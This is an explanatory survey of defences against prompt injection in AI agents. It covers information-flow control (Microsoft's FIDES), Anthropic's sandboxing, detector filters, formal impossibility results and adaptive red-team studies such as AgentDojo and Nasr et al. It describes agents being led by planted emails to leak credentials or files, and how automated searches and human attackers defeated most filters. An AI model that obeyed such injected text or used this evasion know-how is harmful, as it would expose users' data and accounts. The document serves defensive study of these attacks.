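In July 2025 Microsoft grouped its defences against prompt injection into those that prevent it, those that detect it and those that limit its impact. It prefers deterministic measures, such as access controls, to probabilistic ones, such as Spotlighting and Prompt Shields, but considers deterministic detection an unsolved research problem. It therefore designs its products so that a successful injection does not necessarily harm customers. It compares this approach to protections in ordinary software that stop attackers from exploiting a memory error, even though the error remains.

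Its newer work develops this through information-flow control, which labels data by origin and secrecy and enforces rules on where it may go. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version for developers, called FIDES, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps. The software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything the agent derives from that data inherits the strictest labels of its sources. Before each tool call, a separate program compares the labels with the tool's policy and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

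For the email assistant, a stranger's message would be labeled "untrusted", and so would anything the model wrote after reading it. A send tool that refuses untrusted material would then not send the model's output, even if the message had completely misled the model.

The secrecy labels also catch honest mistakes. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to handle his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not allowed to see them yet, has also written to him. Once the agent has read both emails, it can reply without review only to people entitled to read both. Only Alex is, so a reply to Marco needs review. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could have replied to him without review.

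By default, Microsoft also hides untrusted text from the main model, which receives only a placeholder. A second model with no tools reads the text and answers questions about it. This requires an extra model call, and the main model has to work from summaries.

FIDES still depends on correct labels. If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, the software treats them as trusted and public, and Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse that default. The labels can also be too strict, because one untrusted message normally makes the rest of the run untrusted. An assistant that handles a busy inbox might therefore need approval for most of its replies.

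### Anthropic's containment

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from late May 2026, puts limiting the agent's environment ahead of shaping the model's behaviour. Anthropic reasons that training and filters influence what an agent tends to do, while its environment determines what it can do. Better training has made failures less likely, but agents now have more access, so a single failure could do more damage.

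Anthropic isolates its three main products differently. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, works on the user's computer. Its sandbox lets it read files and write within the project folder, but denies it network access by default. Claude Cowork, a tool for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. That code can reach only the folders the user selects, and the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

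The choice of safeguard depends partly on what users can judge. A programmer can usually assess a command before approving it, but an office worker may not understand the command, so Anthropic's Cowork needs a boundary that doesn't rely on approval. Even programmers approved nearly all of Claude Code's requests, which led Anthropic to doubt approval as a safeguard.

Anthropic also describes an attack that filters are poorly suited to catch. In an internal exercise, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste prepared instructions into Claude Code, including one to send out login credentials. Because the request came from the user, a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to flag. Anthropic concludes that only blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of reach would have worked.

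Containment has also failed. An outside researcher reported that Cowork could leak files through Anthropic's own servers, which were on its list of permitted destinations. Anthropic now treats permitting an address as granting access to every function available there. It also found that established isolation software held up but the parts Anthropic had added failed, so builders have reason to test their constraints as thoroughly as their filters.

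### Where vendors still rely on filters and training

All of these companies still try to prevent manipulation. OpenAI says safety training stops most attacks it knows of, and it presents Safe Url as protection against the rest. Microsoft offers Prompt Shields through its Azure cloud service, and Meta publishes an injection filter called Prompt Guard. Meta is also researching whether AI overseers could eventually provide the supervision that its rule requires. Anthropic advises scanning what tools return before the model reads it.

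Constraints don't prevent some harms, which is one reason to keep these defences. For example, banning a model from sending mail doesn't protect a user who acts on a falsified summary. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells builders to expect some attacks to succeed and to combine probabilistic and deterministic measures, because no single measure is enough.

Anthropic's latest step relies more on a model's judgement. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves commands in place of the user. In May Anthropic described auto mode as a layer to use inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for the sandbox. Willison reported that Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude Code plans in August 2026, citing a commissioned evaluation in which no injection succeeded. He agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval,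 but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could catch a routine-looking setup command that installs a malicious package.

OpenAI has added a stricter constraint to ChatGPT but left it off by default. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits outgoing network requests to reduce the risk of data theft, which disables or restricts some useful features. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 and was extending it to personal accounts by June. Willison welcomed the design, but inferred that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, replied that the mode is for people at elevated risk, for whom the protection justifies losing some features. A company can therefore endorse constraints in principle and still judge that the strictest ones remove too much functionality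 for most customers.

### Who carries the responsibility

Advice to limit damage suits vendors in one respect, because it gives much of the work to application builders. Builders have to design permissions and maintain several defences, and Microsoft warns them of added complexity, delays and false positives. OpenAI also asks users of the Atlas agent to stay logged out of websites where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. If a user approves a harmful action, a vendor could later cite that advice.

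Some of this division is reasonable. Only the builder of a refund system knows what a normal refund is, and Willison argues that a vendor cannot protect people who themselves connect unsafe combinations of tools. But only the vendor can retrain the model or change a product's default settings.

The vendors also admit a weakness in products they sell. This admission is more believable than a claim to have fixed the problem would be, because it runs against their immediate interest. The same reasoning doesn't support their claims about their own constraints, which they also sell or publish.

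A sharper criticism comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, which calls the comparison with social engineering misleading. Scams exploit human inattention and trust, and people can learn to recognise them. Prompt injection works because language models cannot reliably separate a user's instructions from an attacker's, a technical flaw that is OpenAI's job to fix. In The Decoder's view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or implies that agents may fall for scams because people do. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, raises a related doubt in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. He argues that using AI to search for attacks catches obvious failures but leaves the underlying problem in place, and he wants clearer boundaries on what agents may do and whose instructions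 they follow.

OpenAI's own Wikipedia example supports the criticism, because early models obeyed planted commands that involved no deception. The comparison also leaves out scale, since a trick that fools one support worker may fail on the next, while an attacker can send the same email to every user of a model.

OpenAI did not respond to The Decoder directly, but its March post contains a partial answer. OpenAI uses the comparison to argue for limits that hold after an agent has been fooled, not to present successful attacks as acceptable. It expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, but says relying on one is not always feasible or affordable. This is a sound reason for builders to add limits now, and they are more necessary if a technical flaw has no known fix. It does not settle whether vendors should offer agents for sensitive work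 while the flaw remains. The Decoder finds that hard to justify for banking or confidential documents, while OpenAI offers its browser agent with confirmations and warnings.

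## Theoretical limits of filters and guarantees of constraints

The advice to limit damage is based on the belief that no filter or training will stop every injection. Formal results are relevant to that belief and to what constraints can guarantee instead. Simple arithmetic also shows how much protection an imperfect filter provides.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

David C's point that an LLM has no built-in distinction between instructions and data follows from how the model works. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers process every token, whether it comes from the system prompt or an incoming email. The word "send" becomes the same list of numbers at the input, whoever wrote it. The model also cannot ignore the email if its task is to summarise it.

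Nothing in this design guarantees that the model will treat the email only as material to work on. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove this formally in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They require that two versions of an untrusted text with the same meaning always lead to the same decisions about refusing, calling tools and saving to memory, even if one version contains unusual characters or ends with a meaningless string. They argue that no mechanism inside a model of this type can guarantee that.

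One part of their proof concerns recognising where text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the model's internal representations of the two kinds of text differ. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. Another part concerns training. Attackers can write a text in endless ways, and developers can train on only some of them, so correct behaviour on the training examples does not certify correct behaviour on the rest.

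Neither part rules out a very good model. At a TV of 0.9998, the formula gives an error of 0.01%. The researchers assume, but do not prove, that representations overlap in the model's deeper layers, and their supporting measurements come from one small model. A model can also behave correctly on wordings it never saw in training. Their standard is also strict, since even a tiny change in the probability of a refusal violates it. When they tried five attack techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both models refused every harmful request. Five techniques are too few to show that either model is safe, but the result illustrates that a model without a guarantee can still resist attacks.

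The argument therefore does not rule out that trained separation could be good enough. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on AI systems that screen job applications, describes fine-tuning as the strongest available evidence that separate channels for instructions and data can work. In one such method, developers reserve special delimiters for themselves and train the model to follow only the text in the instruction channel. The acceptable failure rate depends on the task. One failure in 10,000 might be acceptable for an assistant that sorts newsletters but not for one that makes bank transfers.

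A low attack success rate can also hide a loss of usefulness. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that a model can avoid obeying an injected sentence by either processing it as data or dropping it. If a user asks for a translation of an email that includes the line "forward this to accounts", a model that leaves the line out has resisted the instruction but produced an incomplete translation.

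Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not prevent every harm. A forged invoice can list the wrong account number without containing any instruction to the model, so an agent that treats the invoice purely as data could still pay the forger.

### The proof about weak filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, developers cannot always build an efficient filter that rejects harmful prompts. The result applies to filters that sit outside the model, cannot use its internals, and run significantly faster than the model. The filter must also accept most harmless prompts, and there must be many different harmless prompts.

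The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are mathematical problems that are quick to create but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers working in parallel. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number r, squares it t times, and keeps only the remainder after division by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who knows them can take a shortcut. For example, if r = 2, t = 10 and n = 33, squaring 2 ten times and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33 gives 16. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can instead compute (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, find that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, and get 2⁴ = 16. When the primes are very large, cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that nobody can find the answer much faster than by repeated squaring without knowing the primes.

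In the theorem, the attacker locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle. The puzzle looks like random numbers, so the attacker can use it in place of real ones to generate an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to recover the puzzle, solve it and carry out the instruction, but the filter has too little time to solve it and so cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

Ball and colleagues, however, construct the model in their proof so that it looks for these puzzles and obeys what it finds, and they concede that its behaviour may be "contrived". The theorem shows that every model has an altered version that a much weaker filter cannot protect. It does not show that any given deployed model is open to attack, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture Gluch gave at MIT. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will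 Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore claims more than the theorem proves.

Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks before, including a 2016 theft of over $60 million from smart contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain platform. Their result matters most to someone who has to vouch for a model without inspecting it, such as an outside auditor, and less to a developer willing to assume that the model's maker did not build in a hidden mode.

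The required difference in speed is also larger than it first appears. If the model takes about t steps per token, the formal theorem covers filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and the model took a million steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take fewer than about a thousand. In a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues point out that real filters are much smaller than the models they protect. But a filter that does a tenth of the model's work is still too strong for the formal theorem to apply. They also prove versions for much stronger filters, but in these the model shares a secret with the attacker or publishes a key for attackers to use.

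The revised paper concludes that filtering needs access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's own. This is roughly what the theorem implies for a filter guaranteed to work on every possible model. It does not imply that a filter using little compute is useless on a particular model, or that one using a lot would succeed. According to Marinov and Fitzgerald, the theorem does not rule out filters as powerful as the model, but attackers might be able to fool those as well.

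The theorem can apply to prompt injection because it holds for any definition of harmful behaviour, including sending an email the user never requested. An outside document could carry the disguised prompt to a suitably altered model. Most injections do not use a computation to disguise the prompt, though. Filters can miss emails like OpenAI's restructuring example because they lack context, which someone would have to supply even to a more powerful filter. For most builders, this lack of context is a more practical reason to distrust filters than the theorem is.

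Ball and colleagues also prove a result about filters on a model's output, including filters that run for longer than the model. It concerns harm that is itself hard to recognise, such as damage that appears only when someone carries out a plan. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. A program can check whether a refund exceeds $50 or a recipient is on an approved list, so the theorem does not rule out simple limits on actions.

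Some defences rewrite suspicious prompts before the model reads them. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) argues that such a defence cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. Some prompts lie on the boundary of what counts as safe, with safe prompts arbitrarily close to them. Since the defence leaves those safe prompts unchanged, it must also leave at least one boundary prompt unchanged. The argument does not cover filters that reject prompts outright.

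Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 theorem by Goldwasser and others that gives a guarantee for classifiers that may decline to answer. The classifier looks for two rules that fit all its training examples but disagree about a new input, and abstains if it finds them. It rarely abstains on normal inputs and rarely gives a wrong answer on hostile ones. The theorem requires the correct rule to belong to a class simple enough to learn, which is a strong assumption for recognising manipulation in ordinary language. A filter that rejects every input on which the classifier abstains will also reject more harmless text.

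### False alarms and repeated attempts

False alarms can greatly outnumber real detections because malicious documents are usually rare. Suppose an application reads 100,000 documents, of which 10 contain an injection. Its filter detects 99% of injections and has a false positive rate of 1%. On average, the filter catches 9.9 of the malicious documents. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless ones, which is about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

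If employees spend two minutes on each alarm, they need about 34 hours to find at most ten malicious documents. If the application blocks flagged documents automatically, it also blocks about 1,000 harmless ones. If 1,000 of the documents were malicious, half of the same filter's alarms would be real. To reach that proportion with only 10 malicious documents, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.01%.

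The detection rate also does not measure how many successful attacks the filter prevents. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, since a model may ignore an injected instruction. If the model would follow one in ten, the 10 malicious documents would lead to one successful attack on average without a filter. The filter would then prevent roughly one attack while raising 1,000 false alarms, provided that its errors are unrelated to the model's. If the same persuasive wording both evades the filter and gets the model to comply, the injections that the filter misses are also the most likely to succeed.

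An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 1%, this gives 63% after 100 attempts, as in the earlier example of the 100 emails, and 95% after 300.

Attempts are independent if the result of one does not affect the chance that the next succeeds. An attacker who sends identical copies of an email to a system that always responds in the same way has effectively made one attempt, so the overall chance of success stays at 1%. Learning from earlier attempts raises the overall chance. If an attacker has a 1% chance on each of the first 50 attempts and a 5% chance on each of the next 50, the chance of at least one success is 95%. An attacker who stayed at 1% would need about 300 independent attempts to reach the same chance.

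Defenders can also learn from failed attempts, for example through the monitoring that David C recommends. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure a 5% chance of getting the attacker permanently shut out. The attacker's overall chance is then about 17%, however many attempts they plan:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

An attacker who returns under a new address can start again, so this protection depends on recognising the attacker or the method, not just the account.

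The average number of successes is the same whether or not the attempts are independent. With 300 attempts that each have a 1% chance of success, it is three, even if the attempts are identical copies that either all succeed or all fail. In that case there is a 99% chance of no successes and a 1% chance of 300. The expected-harm formula therefore still works when attempts are related, but it doesn't show how bad the worst case is.

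### Expected loss for a refund agent

In this invented example, a refund agent faces 1,000 fraudulent attempts. Without a defence, 10% succeed and each success costs the company $5,000. A filter lowers the success rate to 1%. A cap in the payment system lowers the loss per success to $50. The last column shows the expected loss after an adaptive attacker learns to get past the filter and the success rate returns to 10%.

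| Defence | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss | Expected loss after the attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $5,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Filter | 1% | $5,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Cap | 10% | $50 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Filter and cap | 1% | $50 | $500 | $5,000 |

The cap does better here partly because of the numbers chosen for the example, in which it reduces the expected loss a hundredfold and the filter only tenfold. With a cap of $1,000, the expected loss would be $100,000, twice the loss with the filter before the attacker adapts. More generally, clever wording can defeat a filter but cannot change a limit that the payment system enforces.

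Attackers can still adapt to a cap by making more attempts. At a 10% success rate, 100,000 attempts to get a $50 refund would bring the loss back to $500,000. If the company also limits the agent's total refunds to $2,000 a day, it can lose no more than that daily, although an attacker could use up the limit and leave honest customers waiting.

The cap also makes the filter less valuable. Before the attacker adapts, the filter saves $450,000 without the cap but only $4,500 with it. Suppose the agent also handles 100,000 honest requests, the filter wrongly stops 1% of them, and each takes $5 of staff time to sort out. These false positives cost $5,000, slightly more than the filter saves with the cap. If 2,000 honest customers are owed more than $50, and staff handle those refunds at the same $5 each, the cap itself costs $10,000.

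Filters are therefore most valuable where developers cannot limit the harm in this way, as with an agent that must read a patient's whole medical record and write to outside addresses.

### What information-flow control guarantees

The nearest equivalent to a cap for data is a rule about where information may go. Ordinary access control, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares to a gate, determines whether an agent may use a file or tool. Information-flow control also tracks what happens to the data after the agent reads it.

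As in Microsoft's FIDES, each label records the data's confidentiality and its integrity, meaning how far the system should trust it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) phrases these as "who may observe this data?" and "what sources influenced this data?" *SPA* (2026) traces the corresponding rules to two classic security models. Bell–LaPadula bars sensitive data from reaching anyone without permission to receive it, and Biba bars untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require trustworthy inputs.

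*APPA* (2026) writes a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of permitted readers and t is the level of trust. The rule that derived data inherits the strictest labels then becomes a formula. Two pieces of data combine to give

(R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

When a system combines two pieces of information, only people permitted to read both may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted piece. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) uses the same rule for trust.

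Suppose the refund agent reads a customer's complaint, which has trust 0 and which the customer and staff may read. The agent then reads internal fraud notes, which have trust 1 and which only staff may read. Everything it writes afterwards has trust 0, and only staff may read it. The program that checks each tool call against a policy therefore blocks an email to the customer, who may not read the notes. It also stops the agent from changing the customer's refund limit, because the tool for doing so requires trust 1.

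The agent's reply might contain nothing from the fraud notes, but the program cannot rely on that. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) says that one can currently only assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs.

This caution is what makes a guarantee possible. For a tool that requires trust 1, the argument has three steps:

1. The software gives all outside text a trust level of 0.
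2. Anything the model writes after reading that text also has trust 0. Further processing cannot raise the level, because the rule always takes the minimum.
3. The checking program compares only the labels with the policy, and refuses the call.

None of these steps uses the attacker's wording, so rewording an attack can't change the outcome. *APPA* assumes that a manipulated or mistaken model may propose any tool call, so the guarantee doesn't depend on training the model against every possible attack. The impossibility result of Pant and colleagues doesn't apply here, because that result excludes systems where a mechanism outside the model authorises tool calls.

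Researchers have proved guarantees of different strengths. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the paper behind Microsoft's FIDES, shows that label tracking can enforce "explicit secrecy", which covers data the agent passes on directly. A stronger property, noninterference, means that changing a secret cannot change anything an outsider can observe, and that changing untrusted text cannot change anything protected. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a form of noninterference for every agent written in its formal language.

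### Harm that the rules allow

These proofs apply only to flows that the policy forbids. The refund agent exists to act on customers' requests, so its policy has to let an untrusted message lead to a refund of up to $50. A customer who lies to get a $50 refund breaks no flow rule. The cap limits the loss, but the labels cannot distinguish a false claim from an honest one.

Stricter policies would prevent more of this harm but also block more legitimate work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that agents may need to follow instructions in outside documentation or release selected confidential facts. An attacker might even send a message to lower the agent's trust level and stop it from doing its job. Developers can let a person or a special check approve exceptions, but for those exceptions the system is only as reliable as that person or check. The paper also suggests softer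 labels that estimate how much an output reveals about each input. These could allow more useful work, but the estimates can be wrong.

Information-flow control does not ensure that answers are true either. The software can correctly label a falsified summary "untrusted" and still show it to the user. A visible warning might help, but the user would have to check the original email to find the mistake.

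Information can also escape indirectly, through side channels. For example, an agent can leak one bit by calling a tool or not. Twenty such bits are enough to identify a six-digit code, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. *The LLMbda Calculus* criticises FIDES's secrecy guarantee for ignoring leaks through an agent's choices. Even a proof of noninterference covers only the channels in its formal model. If that model leaves out timing, an attacker might still learn something from how long the agent takes.

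The checking program enforces whatever policy a developer gives it. If the list of approved recipients includes a mailing list that outsiders can join, the program will let confidential data go there. *SPA* notes that more detailed policies can express finer distinctions but make security depend on whether developers wrote each tool's policy correctly and completely. When a tool has no label, *APPA* records its status as unresolved and checks calls conservatively. This helps when a developer forgets a label, but not when they mark an untrustworthy source as trusted.

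## Controlled tests of filters

Researchers attack working filters under controlled conditions to measure how often they fail, which the theoretical results do not show. The measured failure rate depends heavily on whether the attacker can see that an attack failed and try another.

### How an injection detector works

Most filters for prompt injection, often called detectors, are small language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard were built. Their developers took BERT, a compact model suited to classifying text, and trained it further on harmless prompts and known attacks. Each example is labelled as harmless or as an attack, and training adjusts the model until it gives attacks high scores and harmless text low ones.

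In use, the process has four steps:

1. The application passes each new piece of outside text, such as an email, to the detector before the main model reads it.
2. The detector computes a score s and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, using the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ).
3. The software compares this number with a threshold that the developer has chosen.
4. If the number is above the threshold, the application removes the text, stops the agent or asks a person to look.

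Suppose a filter gives a malicious email a score of 0.9 and a harmless newsletter that tells readers to change their passwords a score of 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both, while 0.7 blocks only the malicious email. If the attacker rewords the email until it scores 0.55, any threshold that catches it also blocks the newsletter.

Developers need a rule for choosing the threshold. The researchers behind *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detectors, trained three of their own and gave each the threshold with the highest F1 score on a separate set of examples. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of injections that the detector catches:

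F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector that catches every attack can still raise many false alarms. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes a test on emails in which a detector from the company Deepset caught every injection, but its precision was only 64%, so more than a third of its alarms were false. That share would be higher in a real inbox, where malicious emails are much rarer.

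Web pages are especially difficult because they are full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. A detector can also learn the wrong lesson if its malicious and harmless examples come from different kinds of page. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, addressed this by giving every attacked page a clean copy that differed only in the injection. They collected 38,675 such pairs, most of them built from injections that a browser agent had met on real websites. During training they penalised ordinary classification errors and added a second penalty:

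penalty = ln(1 + e^(m − s₁ + s₀))

Here s₁ is the score of the attacked page, s₀ is the score of its clean copy, and m is the margin by which s₁ should exceed s₀. The penalty shrinks as the gap grows, which pushes the detector to respond to the injection rather than the page's topic or layout.

The resulting detector wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages when it read them in HTML, the code of web pages, and its accuracy implies that it caught about 98% of injections. OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra, which Chen and colleagues simply prompted to do the same job, caught about 97% but flagged 14% of clean pages. The comparison favours the small detector because it had trained on pages from the same collection. Its false positive rate rose to 7.4% when it read the pages in Markdown, a simpler text format.

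Some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while doing a user's task. A separate check can therefore stop injections that the agent would otherwise follow, even if the same model is used for both.

### AgentDojo and fixed attacks

Testing whether a filter protects an agent requires an agent with tasks to do and data or access that an attacker could misuse. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates this and has become a standard test. It covers office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and online banking. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments. Pairing these with attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address, produced 629 test cases. The injections appear where an outsider could plausibly have written something, such as in an email or on a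 web page.

After each run, a program inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because an injection might fool the judge too. They report the attack success rate and measure utility with and without an attack.

OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of tasks without an attack, and attacks on it succeeded in 48% of cases. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded against Cohere's Command R+, but it completed only 25% of ordinary tasks. A weak model can fail at the attacker's task just as it fails at the user's, so a low attack success rate does not by itself show that a system is secure.

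The researchers then added Protect AI's detector to GPT-4o. The detector checked the result of every tool call and stopped the agent if it found an injection. The attack success rate fell to about 8%, but the detector raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

This test used one fixed attack template, changing only details such as the names and the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack without being robust, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations of tasks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). But *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most published attack success rates still come from fixed sets of attacks.

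### Letting the attacker adapt

In January 2025, NIST published an early demonstration of how much more often attacks can succeed when they are developed for a specific model. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. Working with testers from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and then tried them on office tasks it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

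CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised the average success rate across five attacker goals from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. Repetition helped the attacker less than it would have if every attempt had an independent 57% chance, because then at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Some attacks must therefore have kept failing however often CAISI repeated them.

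These tests measured the model's own resistance, with no separate filter, but researchers can let an attacker adapt to a filter in the same way. They use "adaptive" loosely, though. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* replaced failed attacks with versions adapted to the target model, but the attacker never saw the detector's scores. Such attacks may work better against the model without being any better at getting past the detector. *PIDS-Bench* excludes adaptive attackers.

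### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The best-known adaptive test, which David C cited for the NCSC, is by Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In October 2025, they described attacks on twelve defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences target jailbreaks and the rest mainly target prompt injection.

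Three of the defences, Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO, rely on prompting. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks. Another three, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a secret. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as coming from the outside text.

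The researchers considered attackers who could see everything inside the model, only its outputs and their scores, or only its outputs. They tested the filters with an automated search that received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. One language model proposed new versions of an attack, another rated how close each came to succeeding, and a program returned the promising ones for improvement. The search could make up to 800 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo cases. For several other defences, the researchers instead trained an attacking model by rewarding it for progress.

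The table shows results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. "Queries" is the median number of queries used in successful searches.

| Defence | Utility without attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
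| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Nasr and colleagues describe the attack success rates against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor as above 90%, although their rounded figures are 90%, 94% and 90%. PIGuard did best, but the search still succeeded against it in 71% of cases. Many successful attacks looked like routine office procedures and contained no obvious attempt to override the user, the same difficulty OpenAI described with its restructuring email. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either.

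The researchers write that detectors had higher false positive rates than the other defences, but the figures they give are for utility. With PIGuard or Protect AI's detector in place, the agent completed 39% of ordinary tasks instead of 74%. PromptGuard barely reduced utility, which does not fit the researchers' statement that every filter did substantial harm, but it also stopped very few of the fixed attacks. None of the four filters combined good protection with normal utility, even before the attacker adapted.

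Hardening defences did no better than filters in the study. MetaSecAlign, a specially trained model, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search raised it to 96%. Attacks succeeded in every case tried against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and in up to 98% of cases against RPO.

### What human attackers added

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks, watched the agent respond and tried again, without knowing which defences, if any, were in place. Participants and the automated search both attacked 29 combinations of model and defence. At least one participant succeeded in every combination, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

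The 100% figure is for all participants combined, and most single attempts failed. In the challenge with Protect AI's detector, 8% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rate against GPT-5 rounded to zero. In several challenges the success rate was higher with the defence than without it. Participants differed in skill and spent different amounts of effort on each challenge, so this doesn't mean that the defences helped attackers.

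### How generous the test was to the attacker

The researchers gave attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much work that would take. The search also used the detector's confidence score, which someone emailing a stranger's assistant would never see. The monitoring that David C recommends might also stop such a sender long before the 800th attempt.

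These objections are weaker than they seem. The successful searches on Gemini needed a median of 21 to 46 queries to beat a filter, so most of the query budget went unused. Only Model Armor is proprietary, so an attacker can run any of the other three filters on their own computer, see every score and send the finished email once. They would still have to guess how the victim's agent would respond.

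A more serious limit is that the twelve defences ran on different benchmarks with different attack methods, and Nasr and colleagues say the results are not necessarily comparable. Even between the filters in the table, a difference of a few percentage points on 80 cases means little. The results also depend on the base model. When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 49% of cases against PIGuard and 56% against Model Armor, compared with 75% with no defence.

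The study also leaves out designs such as CaMeL, which plan their actions before reading outside text, because the attack was guaranteed to fail against them in most of the chosen cases. According to the study, such designs also suit only some tasks and reduce utility. The results therefore do not compare filters with impact constraints.

Nasr and colleagues call detectors a "useful—but limited—component" of a broader defence, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The fixed-attack results support this for PIGuard, which reduced the attack success rate from 30% to zero.

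### Newer detectors

Developers have released better detectors since 2025, but few have undergone a strong adaptive test. *AlignSentinel* (2026) presents a detector that missed only slightly more attacks after the attacker adapted. The attacker ran GCG, an automated method that edits an attack piece by piece, for 50 steps per example. The paper that introduced GCG used 500 steps, so this result is encouraging but comes from a short test.

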